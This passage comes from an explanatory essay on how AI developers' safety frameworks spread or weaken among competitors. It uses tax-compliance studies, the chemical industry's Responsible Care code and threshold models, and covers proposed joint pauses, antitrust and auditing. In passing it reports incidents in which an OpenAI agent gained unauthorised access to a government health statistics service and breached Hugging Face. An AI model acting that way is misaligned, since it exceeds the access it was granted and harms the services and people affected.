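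The evidence that weakening is common is stronger than the evidence that it spreads between companies. Zhu found that three-quarters of material changes weakened, removed or moved a commitment, but the same pattern would appear if each company had separately found its promises too burdensome.

Some companies now support a joint pause instead. The Future of Life Institute reports that, within days of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would also support a pause. Each would stop only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. In the two-firm example, this would correspond to all of them starting low.

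### Promises and practice

Developers have weakened their promises more than their existing safeguards. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had. It kept its classifiers, its controls on who may bypass them, and its existing security against theft. It mainly gave up a promise about future models.

OpenAI's old thresholds still affected what the company did after it added the competitor clause. More than a year later, it slowed Astra's development because of the model's cyber abilities, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026).

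Some developers had failed to keep their frameworks even without changing them. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, describes three cases:

- xAI set a rule in August 2025 that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the rule did not apply to coding models.
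- On 12 February 2026 Google released an improved version of its Deep Think system, which more than doubled an earlier model's score on a reasoning test. Google first pointed to safety tests of the older model, then said that it had run more.
- The same month OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cyber attacks, without safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework appeared to require. The company called its own wording ambiguous.

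The xAI and Google cases came before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, so that decision cannot have caused them. None of the three companies cited a competitor to justify itself. Each argued that its rule did not apply or that it had already complied. A developer can make either argument without a competitor clause and without a rival having acted first.

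## Are competing developers like neighbouring taxpayers?

AI developers compete with one another, whereas the Austrian households that registered their televisions did not compete with their neighbours. If one developer delays a model for three months to finish its safeguards, its rivals can sign up its customers in the meantime. Its caution therefore affects its rivals' earnings, as well as what they know and how they want to be seen.

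Some taxpayers compete too. An Italian plumber who hides income can undercut one who doesn't, although Galbiati and Zanella's model leaves this out. Bajgar (2025), in *Tax Compliance of Multinationals and Industry Concentration in the European Union*, measured the advantage of avoiding tax, using a 2016 reform that made large multinationals report their profits and taxes country by country. Compared with groups outside the reform, these companies complied more and sold less. Each extra percentage point on their effective tax rate went with a 1.8% fall in sales. Industries whose top firms had to report also became less concentrated, so smaller competitors probably gained some of the lost business. *Corporate Tax Avoidance and Sales* finds the same advantage in the United States, where growing tax avoidance by large firms has strengthened their hold on their markets.

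### A dozen firms and millions of households

A household gets back almost none of the tax it pays. In a country of ten million households, one that pays an extra $1,000 receives about a hundredth of a cent of it in public services, if everyone benefits equally. There are few enough AI developers that each can get back some of the benefit of its own safeguards. Suppose a safeguard costs $12 million and makes people trust AI enough to earn the industry an extra $24 million. A developer with a twelfth of the market would get back $2 million, so it has no financial reason to act alone. A developer with 60% of the market would get back $14.4 million, so it would pay for the safeguard whatever its rivals did.

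In a small group, one developer's choice can also influence the others. The linear model assumes that each taxpayer takes the others' average compliance as given, which is reasonable when other taxpayers won't see that person's return. A developer has more reason to adopt a safety framework if it expects rivals to follow, as Anthropic hoped they would, and less if it expects them to overtake it.

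Developers also write their own obligations, so a developer that keeps eight of its ten promises can raise its compliance from 80% to 100% by deleting the other two. If developers copied one another's deletions, their measured compliance would rise together while their safeguards stayed the same or got worse.

The last difference is enforcement. California does not appear to have fined any developer yet, so developers have had little chance to learn from one another's punishments.

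### When a rival's safeguards help and when they hurt

Economic theory does not settle whether a company should imitate its rivals or do the opposite. *Local Peer Effects and Corporate Investment* (Bao and Goetz, 2018) makes this point about investment, and it applies to safeguards too.

Suppose two developers, A and B, each earn $100 million a year if both have weak safeguards. Strong safeguards cost $10 million to run. If only one developer has them, its products arrive later and it loses $20 million in sales. Its rival gains $10 million of those sales, and the customers behind the other $10 million stop buying AI products. If both developers have strong safeguards, cautious buyers such as hospitals start to trust the industry and bring each developer an extra $25 million.

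| A's profit with shared trust, in $ million | B has strong safeguards | B has weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A has strong safeguards | 115 | 70 |
| A has weak safeguards | 110 | 100 |
| A's gain from strong safeguards | +5 | −30 |

Developer A will choose strong safeguards only if developer B has them, and the same is true of B. The peer effect is therefore positive, and either both developers will have strong safeguards or neither will.

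Now suppose that hospitals don't care, but legislators are planning a rule that would cost each developer $30 million. They will drop it if at least one developer is careful. If both developers have weak safeguards, the rule takes effect and each makes a profit of $100 million after paying that cost. If only one is careful, it loses just $5 million in sales because its customers are loyal. Its faster rival gains $15 million, partly from people who had never used AI before.

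| A's profit with free-riding, in $ million | B has strong safeguards | B has weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A has strong safeguards | 120 | 115 |
| A has weak safeguards | 145 | 100 |
| A's gain from strong safeguards | −25 | +15 |

A will now choose strong safeguards only if B does not have them, so the peer effect is negative. One developer ends up with strong safeguards, and the other benefits from them. Each would rather be the developer without them, which earns $145 million instead of $115 million, so both may wait for the other to act.

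The examples differ in four amounts. Let T be what each developer gains from trust when both are careful, and P what each gains when at least one is. Let L be the sales that a lone careful developer loses, and G the sales that its careless rival gains. B's decision to be careful then changes A's gain from being careful by:

T − P + L − G

This is 25 − 0 + 20 − 10 = 35 in the first example and 0 − 30 + 5 − 15 = −40 in the second. The cost of running the safeguards is not in the formula, so a high cost makes a developer less likely to adopt a safeguard but does not determine whether it follows its rivals. Rivalry for customers does not determine this by itself either. If all the customers a careful developer loses go to its rival, and nobody else enters or leaves the market, L equals G and the two cancel out.

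In the linear model, b is positive in the first example and negative in the second. If b is −0.5, the social multiplier is two-thirds, so an outside push that would raise everyone's safeguards by 6 points without peer effects raises them by 4.

Different safeguards probably belong to different cases. A framework is easy to publish, and a leading developer without one stands out, so publication should spread. A long pause is closer to the second case. Karnofsky expects some of Anthropic's close competitors to treat a pause as an opportunity, which would make G large. Bioweapon filters may lie in between. They protect the public much better when every capable model has them, but a developer has a commercial reason to care about this only if an attack using a rival's model would also hurt its own business.

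### Companies that follow one another's tax planning

Tax research on competing companies is more relevant to AI developers than research on households. Most of the company research concerns tax planning, the largely legal ways companies reduce their taxes, so it applies more to developers that weaken their safety frameworks than to those that break them.

Armstrong, Glaeser and Kepler (2019), in *Strategic Reactions in Corporate Tax Planning*, found that both increases and decreases in tax planning spread among competitors. When something outside a firm's control led its competitors to do more or less tax planning, the firm changed its own in the same direction.

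Armstrong and colleagues found evidence that firms did not want to look more aggressive about tax than their competitors, which resembles the reputation effect in the household models. When competitors pay less tax, a firm can pay less without standing out. They also found some evidence that firms learned tax planning from one another.

*Taxes and Peer Effects* (Bird, Edwards and Ruchti, 2018) uses changes of executive to test whether a company's tax rate affects its competitors' rates. Some executives tend to raise or lower the tax rate of whatever company they manage, so when one arrives or leaves, the company's rate can change for reasons unrelated to its industry or the tax law. If its competitors' rates then change too, a shared cause is an unlikely explanation.

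Competitors responded by only roughly 10%. If that corresponds to b = 0.1, the social multiplier is about 1.1, far below the estimates of 2 for Austrian letters and 3 for Italian small businesses.

The response also appeared in the tax rates that companies reported in their accounts, but not in the cash they paid. The two can differ because accounting rules sometimes let a company record a tax expense earlier or later than it pays the tax. A company can therefore bring its reported rate closer to its competitors' without changing how much tax it pays. If developers behave the same way, their published frameworks will become more alike but their safeguards will not.

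It is less clear whether firms pay special attention to market leaders. In *Product Market Power and Tax Avoidance*, Lynch (2014) describes a study he wrote with Thomas Kubick and two colleagues, published in 2015, which used company accounts from 1993 to 2010. Firms with more market power avoided more tax. Other firms' tax outcomes moved towards the industry average and, after the researchers allowed for this, also towards those of the market leaders. Lynch does not say how large either movement was.

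Some of the movement towards the average could have happened without imitation, because a company with an unusually low tax bill one year is likely to have a more ordinary one the next. Armstrong and colleagues used outside shocks, which are a better way to identify cause, and found no consistent evidence that firms follow leaders. So the prominence of Anthropic or OpenAI alone is not a strong reason to expect other developers to copy them.

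### The chemical industry's code

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The leak also hurt other chemical companies. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls found that most people, except those who lived near a plant, did not distinguish between chemical companies.

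The main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code that all its members had to adopt. King and Lenox (2000) explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the code covered more than 100 management practices but did not require any company to cut its pollution by a set amount. Members set their own targets and reported their progress in an annual self-assessment, which the chief executive signed and nobody outside the company had to check. A member of the association's board described this approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

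Responsible Care is therefore more like the early safety frameworks than a tax is. It is also especially useful to researchers, because American factories must report their emissions of many toxic chemicals to the government. King and Lenox used these reports for 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to the more toxic chemicals and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry.

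About 130 of the firms took part in 1990, and 160 by 1996. They tended to be large, specialised in chemicals and well known. The researchers measured how well known a firm was by asking business students which companies they recognised. Companies like these have the most to lose if people distrust the whole industry. King and Lenox suggest that a company as large as DuPont could gain from joining even if smaller firms did nothing, for the same reason that a developer with 60% of the market might pay for a safeguard on its own.

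Firms that polluted more than comparable firms were also more likely to join the programme. They had more to learn from it and more to gain from its protection, since a member that had an accident could say it had followed accepted practice. If AI developers are similar, those with the most dangerous models may be the keenest to have a framework, so having one would not be a sign of unusual caution.

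Members did not improve faster than other firms. In the simpler of the two main analyses, they improved more slowly, by about a ninth of a standard deviation a year. In the other, which compared each firm with itself over time, the difference was not statistically significant. That analysis used less data, because it relied on the few firms that joined or left after 1990.

Non-members cleaned up faster after the programme began. Their annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, members influenced other firms by exposing them to criticism rather than by giving them an example to imitate. Joining may have protected members from the same pressure.

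### Later research on Responsible Care

Firms chose whether to join Responsible Care, so simply comparing members with non-members could understate the programme's effect. If firms that found it hard to reduce pollution joined to get help, members would look worse than non-members even if the programme worked. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. One of their methods used the circumstances of a company's other plants. For example, political pressure on a plant in New Jersey might lead its owner to join, but would not directly change how much the owner's plant in Louisiana pollutes. Any change in Louisiana after the company joins is then more likely to be due to the programme.

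The result was worse for Responsible Care than the original study's. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership cancelled out more than three years of progress. The size of the effect depends on the method. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, found no average change in pollution relative to a plant's size, and an increase of 7% to 9% in some versions of the analysis. Neither the draft nor the later paper found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

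Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran put the cost of accidents in the American chemical industry at $3 billion to $5 billion a year and found that the programme helped reduce them. A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. A developer has a similar private reason to stop its models from leaking its secrets or breaking its systems, but less reason to spend money on preventing harm to strangers.

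All this evidence on pollution comes from the years when nobody had to check members' reports. The programme made independent certification compulsory in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. The industry had already begun to change its approach by 2002, when it answered its critics in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* by citing a new management system and a security programme with outside verification. In the same article, Lenox credited the industry's overall improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

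The American nuclear industry had outside enforcement much earlier. After the Three Mile Island accident, its companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. The institute twice passed its findings to the government's nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox cite research that considers this programme highly successful. But nuclear companies were also fewer than chemical companies and competed less because of regulation, so the threat of a shutdown may not explain all of the difference. AI developers are few, like nuclear companies, but they compete at least as hard as chemical companies.

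### Which parts of the tax models survive

Conformity and learning apply best to competing AI developers, because companies respond to their competitors' tax planning for both reasons. The reflection problem also applies in full. Chemical companies that joined the same code already differed from those that didn't, so researchers needed special methods to separate the code's effect from those differences.

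The linear model should be changed so that b varies by safeguard and can be negative. It should also depend on which company is responding to which. Suppose a smaller developer matches half of any change by the market leader, but the leader matches only a tenth of any change by the smaller one. A push that would by itself raise the leader's safeguards by 10 points then raises the two developers' combined total by 15.8 points. The same push on the smaller developer raises that total by only 11.6 points. In the original model, the total would be the same whichever developer received the push.

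The Austrian and Italian multipliers of 2 and 3 do not apply to AI developers. The studies of corporate taxes suggest a much smaller effect among competitors, and Bird and colleagues found it only in what companies reported. The share of obligations that a developer meets is also a poor substitute for a taxpayer's compliance rate, so a researcher would have to measure the safeguards directly.

Congestion fails for now as well, because there is hardly any enforcement yet for offenders to overload.

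## What would make adoption nearly universal?

The linear model has a single equilibrium. If b is less than 1, an outside push raises compliance by a fixed multiple of its direct effect, and compliance returns to its earlier level when the push ends. Publishing a safety framework may work differently, because a company either publishes or doesn't, and some companies may wait until enough rivals have published. A small push can then have a very large effect or hardly any, and the effect can last after the push ends.

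### Thresholds

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gives each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person does. His main example is a riot, where a larger crowd lowers each person's chance of arrest. A radical may riot alone, while a respectable citizen may wait until 80% of the crowd has joined.

In Granovetter's example, 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, then the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows. Granovetter remarks that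 newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in one square and a demented troublemaker in the other, although the two crowds are almost identical.

The average threshold is therefore a poor predictor of what a group will do. In another of Granovetter's examples, the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people riot if the standard deviation is just under 12.2, but nearly everyone does if it is just over, because the wider spread gives the crowd just enough people with low thresholds to set off the rest.

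Luck also affects how far adoption spreads. Suppose crowds of 100 form at random in a city where people's thresholds for joining a riot are spread evenly from 0% to 99%. About 37% of the crowds will have nobody willing to start, and another 14% will have one starter and nobody with a threshold of 1%, so about half will produce at most one rioter. Small groups of companies are just as exposed to chance. If each of twelve AI developers had a one-in-twelve chance of being willing to publish first, there would be a 35% chance that none would be willing.

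### Tipping points

Let p be the share of a group that complies now, and F(p) the share whose threshold for complying is at or below p. Those people will comply next period, so compliance will then be F(p).

Suppose 20% of a group comply whatever the others do, 20% never comply, and the remaining 60% have thresholds spread evenly between 30% and 70%. If 55% comply today, 57.5% will comply next period, then about 61%, 67% and 75%, until compliance settles at 80%. If 45% comply today, the figure falls to 42.5%, then about 39%, 33% and 25%, and settles at 20%.

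On a graph of F(p) against p, a 45-degree line marks the points where next period's compliance equals today's. Compliance rises wherever the curve is above this line and falls wherever it is below. In the example, the curve crosses the line at 20%, 50% and 80%. The crossings at 20% and 80% are stable, because compliance returns to them after a small change. The crossing at 50% is unstable, so it is the tipping point.

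The slope of the curve corresponds to b. The slope is 1.5 at the 50% tipping point, so a gap of 5 points from that point grows to 7.5 points in the next period and about 11 in the one after. The slope is zero at the stable crossings.

The economist Thomas Schelling studied similar models in the 1970s, using examples such as jaywalking, applause and seminar attendance. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* describes his main finding as being that such models can have several resting points.

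In 2001 William Brock and Steven Durlauf worked out when a group can have more than one. In their model, a person's choice depends on private reasons h, which everyone shares, on a pull J towards what the others choose, and on individual tastes that vary at random. Let m run from −1, when nobody complies, to +1, when everyone does. The group settles where:

m = tanh(β(h + Jm))

Here tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and +1, and β is larger when tastes vary less. If βJ is less than 1, there is only one outcome. If βJ is greater than 1 and h is not too strong in either direction, there are two stable outcomes with a tipping point between them.

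With h at zero and βJ at 1.5, for example, compliance settles at either 7% or 93%. If h rises until private reasons alone would lead just over 60% of people to comply, only a high outcome remains. A law can raise h this much without persuading everybody.

Tax models with social customs, such as Myles and Naylor's, can have both a high-evasion and a low-evasion outcome for the same reason. In the earlier example, hiding a first dollar gained 27 cents, and honesty was worth 40 cents multiplied by the share of honest neighbours. If all taxpayers are alike, each prefers honesty when more than 27/40, or 67.5%, of their neighbours are honest. Under the same tax law, a town where 70% are honest will therefore move towards full honesty, while a town where 60% are honest will move towards universal evasion.

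If the tax office in the second town raises the chance of an audit from 5% to 12%, the gain from hiding a dollar falls to 22.8 cents and the threshold falls to 57%, so everyone becomes honest. The office can then go back to auditing 5%, because full honesty is well above the old threshold of 67.5%.

### Following others because they may know more

People also follow one another because they think the others are better informed. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch analysed this in 1992 as an information cascade.

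Suppose developers decide one after another whether a safety framework is worth publishing. Each does a private study that is right 70% of the time, and sees earlier developers' decisions but not their results. If the first two publish, the third can infer that both had favourable results. Those two results outweigh its own even if its own is unfavourable, so it publishes. Every later developer reasons in the same way, and nobody learns anything from their decisions. About 16% of such cascades lead to the wrong decision, because the first two studies were both mistaken.

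These cascades break easily. Ten adopters offer no more evidence than the first two did, so one published unfavourable study of the same quality is enough to make the next developer rely on its own judgement again. Thresholds based on reputation are more stable, because a company that publishes a framework to avoid the embarrassment of being the only holdout will still have that reason after reading that frameworks do little good.

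OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 was bad news of this kind, because OpenAI had a safety framework that did not prevent it. The breach would have been a good test of whether developers were in a cascade, but by then the law required the largest developers to have a framework, whatever they thought of it.

### An example with twelve developers

The thresholds below are invented. Each is the number of other developers that must have a framework before a given developer wants one too.

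| Developer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | K | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others needed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Never |

Developer A publishes first, B and C follow, and then D. Adoption stalls at four developers because E and F will each publish only after five others have.

If all the developers except L somehow published, none would have a reason to stop, since each would see ten others. But K needs all ten. If A then withdrew for good, K would see only nine and withdraw. J would then see eight and withdraw too, and so on down to E and F, leaving only B, C and D with frameworks. If K needed nine others instead of ten, it would stay, and so would everyone else apart from A.

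Now suppose a law binds A, B, C, D and E. Four of them would have published anyway, so the law directly adds only E's framework. That is enough to get F to publish, F's framework is enough to get G to publish, and so on up to K. In total, the law adds seven frameworks.

| What happens | Developers with a framework at the end |
|---|---|
| No law | 4 |
| Eleven publish without a law, then A withdraws | 3 |
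| A law binds A to E | 11 |
| A law binds A to E, eleven publish, then F withdraws | 5 |

The law also makes recovery possible. If F withdraws and later changes its mind, it still sees five others, so it publishes again and the rest return. Without the law, A's return would bring the total to only four.

This result depends on there being no gap after E. If F needed six others instead of five, the law would produce only five frameworks. A law that covered H through L would still bring in everyone, because it would take the total from four to nine. So it matters whether a law covers companies that would otherwise hold out. The American and European laws mostly cover companies that had already published frameworks.

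Some rivals may also influence a developer more than others. In Granovetter's example, a person who will join a riot once half the crowd has joined sees 48 rioters among 100 people. If friends count double and 15 of the person's 20 friends are rioting, the person perceives 52.5% rather than 48%, and joins. If E counted A twice because A was the market leader, E would publish without any law, and adoption would reach eleven. However, the research on corporate tax planning found no consistent evidence that companies follow leaders.

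The threshold model does not apply to safeguards that a company would rather leave to its rivals. If each adoption makes the remaining companies less willing to adopt, F(p) slopes downwards and crosses the 45-degree line only once, so there is no tipping point.

### Legal floors

Existing laws probably do more to stop companies withdrawing their safety frameworks than to make more companies adopt them. New laws elsewhere could reach more companies. In November 2026 Australia announced plans for a new AI regulator and for security duties on frontier developers, including outside evaluation of their models and continuing disclosure of their safety frameworks. In *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, White describes the plans as a response to an OpenAI agent's unauthorised access to a government health statistics service in June.

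The White House is considering giving its September accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Dario Amodei wants Congress to go further. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and would limit how fast AI can be used to improve itself.

Amodei adds that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could still require more. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses this passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A federal ceiling could undo the tipping that stricter state laws had achieved.

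### Verification

A company can count how many rivals have frameworks, but it has to judge for itself how many use a safeguard in private. Suppose company G would adopt a costly safeguard if six others had it. If eight have it but G can confirm only four, G won't adopt it.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes to solve this with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have employee-like access and check whether a company follows its own commitments. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the idea without waiting for its rivals, and by November it had begun working with such evaluators.

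AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a more ambitious plan. Independent assessors would estimate the risk each company creates, and the government would cap it, for instance at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. The project considers this the best system in principle but admits it would take longer to prepare and might be hard to run competently. Nobody can yet measure such a risk precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%.

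Incident reports are a cheaper check, but they depend on companies knowing what to report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the Australian breach. LawAI thinks this may be partly because the law's definition of a reportable incident is unclear.

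### Pledges that take effect together

No company has to go first if all the promises take effect at once. In the twelve-developer example, every company except L could sign a pledge to publish once eleven had signed. Signing would be safe because no company would have to publish if fewer than eleven signed, and adoption would rise from four to eleven without a law. If the pledge required all twelve signatures, L could block it by not signing.

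Most of the 2026 proposals to slow AI development are conditional in this way, including Anthropic's proposal for a joint pause (summarised by Fudan University). In July more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a statement, Pacing the Frontier, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development (reported by SmarterX). Fortune (2026) cites experts who say the companies want neutral rules that bind everyone at the same time.

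The obstacles, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), are that about 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI and that American companies and officials fear slowing down alone would give China the lead. A statement hosted by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September called on all frontier laboratories to negotiate a joint pacing framework that outsiders could verify.

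Only one step of Amodei's September plan, the embedded evaluators, was unconditional. The other two, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries and coordination with authoritarian governments, depend on other people agreeing. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported his call. Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI would slow down, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

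In his November essay, Amodei still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also disclosed a training delay at Anthropic (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). By early December the companies did not appear to have agreed on any joint limit.

Meta is the obvious obstacle to such an agreement within the United States. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the public positions of five companies and finds that Meta rejects review before release and argues that delaying a model "even by a month" could make the country lose its lead. Meta is therefore like L in the example. A pledge to publish could leave L out, but a slowdown is harder to arrange without L, because a company that doesn't slow down can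 take customers from all the others.

*Coordinated Pausing* describes four ways to organise a pause when a model turns out to be dangerous. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree in advance to pause together, or hire a single auditor and all pause if any of their models failed the auditor's tests. The law could also require them to pause, and only this would work on a company that refuses to join.

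### The antitrust objection

Antitrust law forbids competitors to make certain agreements that restrict what they sell, and a joint pause could look like one. If three companies agreed to delay their next models, customers would have fewer products to choose from and might pay more for the old ones. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned in June that the law might prevent the kind of coordinated pause Anthropic had raised. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) had already reported concern inside the companies that working with rivals on safety would attract regulators' attention, and it quotes Anthropic's request for official guidance on what is allowed.

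The objection is much stronger against agreements that reduce output, such as agreeing not to train a larger model, than against those that don't, such as agreeing on how to test a model for bioweapon risks. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination on pacing are legally difficult and need government support.

In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, and that collective safety mattered more than getting an antitrust exemption first. He compared this to airlines and aircraft makers, which have long cooperated on safety while competing. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, also reports that a defence bill included a limited exemption proposed by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff. The exemption would cover sharing data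 on biological threats, cyber attacks and Chinese espionage, so even if it becomes law it will not protect an agreement to slow down.

### The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, does not appear to have launched by early December.

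The plan began publicly with a proposal that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made in July, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). He suggested a body modelled on FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted the government to take part. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that this version stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang opposed it, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

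The authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors. It would also turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific standards. This could matter most for compliance with frameworks, because a company would find it harder to argue that a rule did not apply to its model if someone else had written it. The candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who helped develop the idea of safety frameworks before any company had one. The companies had not yet approached everyone on their list.

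The plan has two weaknesses as a way to make adoption nearly universal. Its founders already have frameworks, so their membership doesn't increase adoption, and the working group expects to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of assessments. The new authority also has no announced enforcement powers. American law requires nearly every stockbroker that deals with the public to join FINRA, which a federal regulator supervises. Without similar backing, the new authority would be closer to the chemical industry's Responsible Care program in its early years, when members faced neither outside checks nor expulsion.

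Some people in the industry fear that the authority will be strong enough to keep competitors out. If the largest companies define what counts as a frontier model and which auditors qualify, a small open-source developer could face costs imposed by its rivals. More companies might join if hold-outs had seats on the authority from the start, though the hold-outs would probably use those seats to argue for weaker standards.

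### Hold-outs beyond American and European law

Most of the leading developers without a framework are Chinese, and one is in Abu Dhabi. The EU's AI Act still applies to them if they offer their models in Europe, so those that want European customers have a reason to comply. That reason is weaker for a company that gives its models away, because people can keep using copies they have already downloaded.

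Other companies' example alone may not persuade these developers. If they respond mainly to domestic competitors, as the European firms in the AI investment experiment did, another American framework will have little effect on them, but one from DeepSeek might influence Alibaba. So far Shanghai AI Lab is the only leading Chinese developer with a framework, so a company that needs at least two domestic examples before adopting one doesn't have them yet.

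The Chinese government could act faster by setting a deadline like the one before the Paris summit. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He notes that the White House has taken steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline wouldn't require any developer to publish a framework, but it is a first step toward coordination between the two governments.

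Hold-outs in China can therefore probably be tipped into publishing, more easily by their own government or by foreign customers than by Anthropic's example.

### From publishing to keeping

Suppose a law requires all twelve developers in the example to publish a framework. Following a framework is harder than publishing one, so assume that each company's threshold for following its own is three higher than its threshold for publishing, and that it counts only the rivals that follow theirs. Developer A now needs three others, and B and C need four. Since every company needs at least three others to go first, none starts, and all twelve publish frameworks they don't follow.

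If auditors force A, B, C, D and E to keep theirs, the total stays at five, because F will keep its own only if it sees eight others do so. When a law required the same five companies to publish, adoption reached eleven.

Real developers are not this passive. OpenAI slowed Astra's development because its framework required it to, without waiting for a rival to do the same. Universal publication would also help in some ways. Employees, journalists and auditors can compare a company's conduct with its promises only if they can read those promises, and California requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish.

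Having to publish a safety framework would also give companies a reason to promise less, and they could weaken their commitments, as Zhu found developers often do. Once every company has a framework, customers and regulators could no longer tell careful developers from careless ones by whether they have one, and would have to judge by audits instead.

Those audits will be informative only if the auditors are free to report bad news. Pielemeier and colleagues find that Google wants established audit firms to begin by checking whether a company followed its own process. This would directly test whether the company keeps its commitments, but it would also reward a company for setting itself easy rules. Anthropic's proposals go furthest on independence and include assigning assessors at random, because an auditor whom the company did not choose has less to lose by reporting that it broke its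 commitments.
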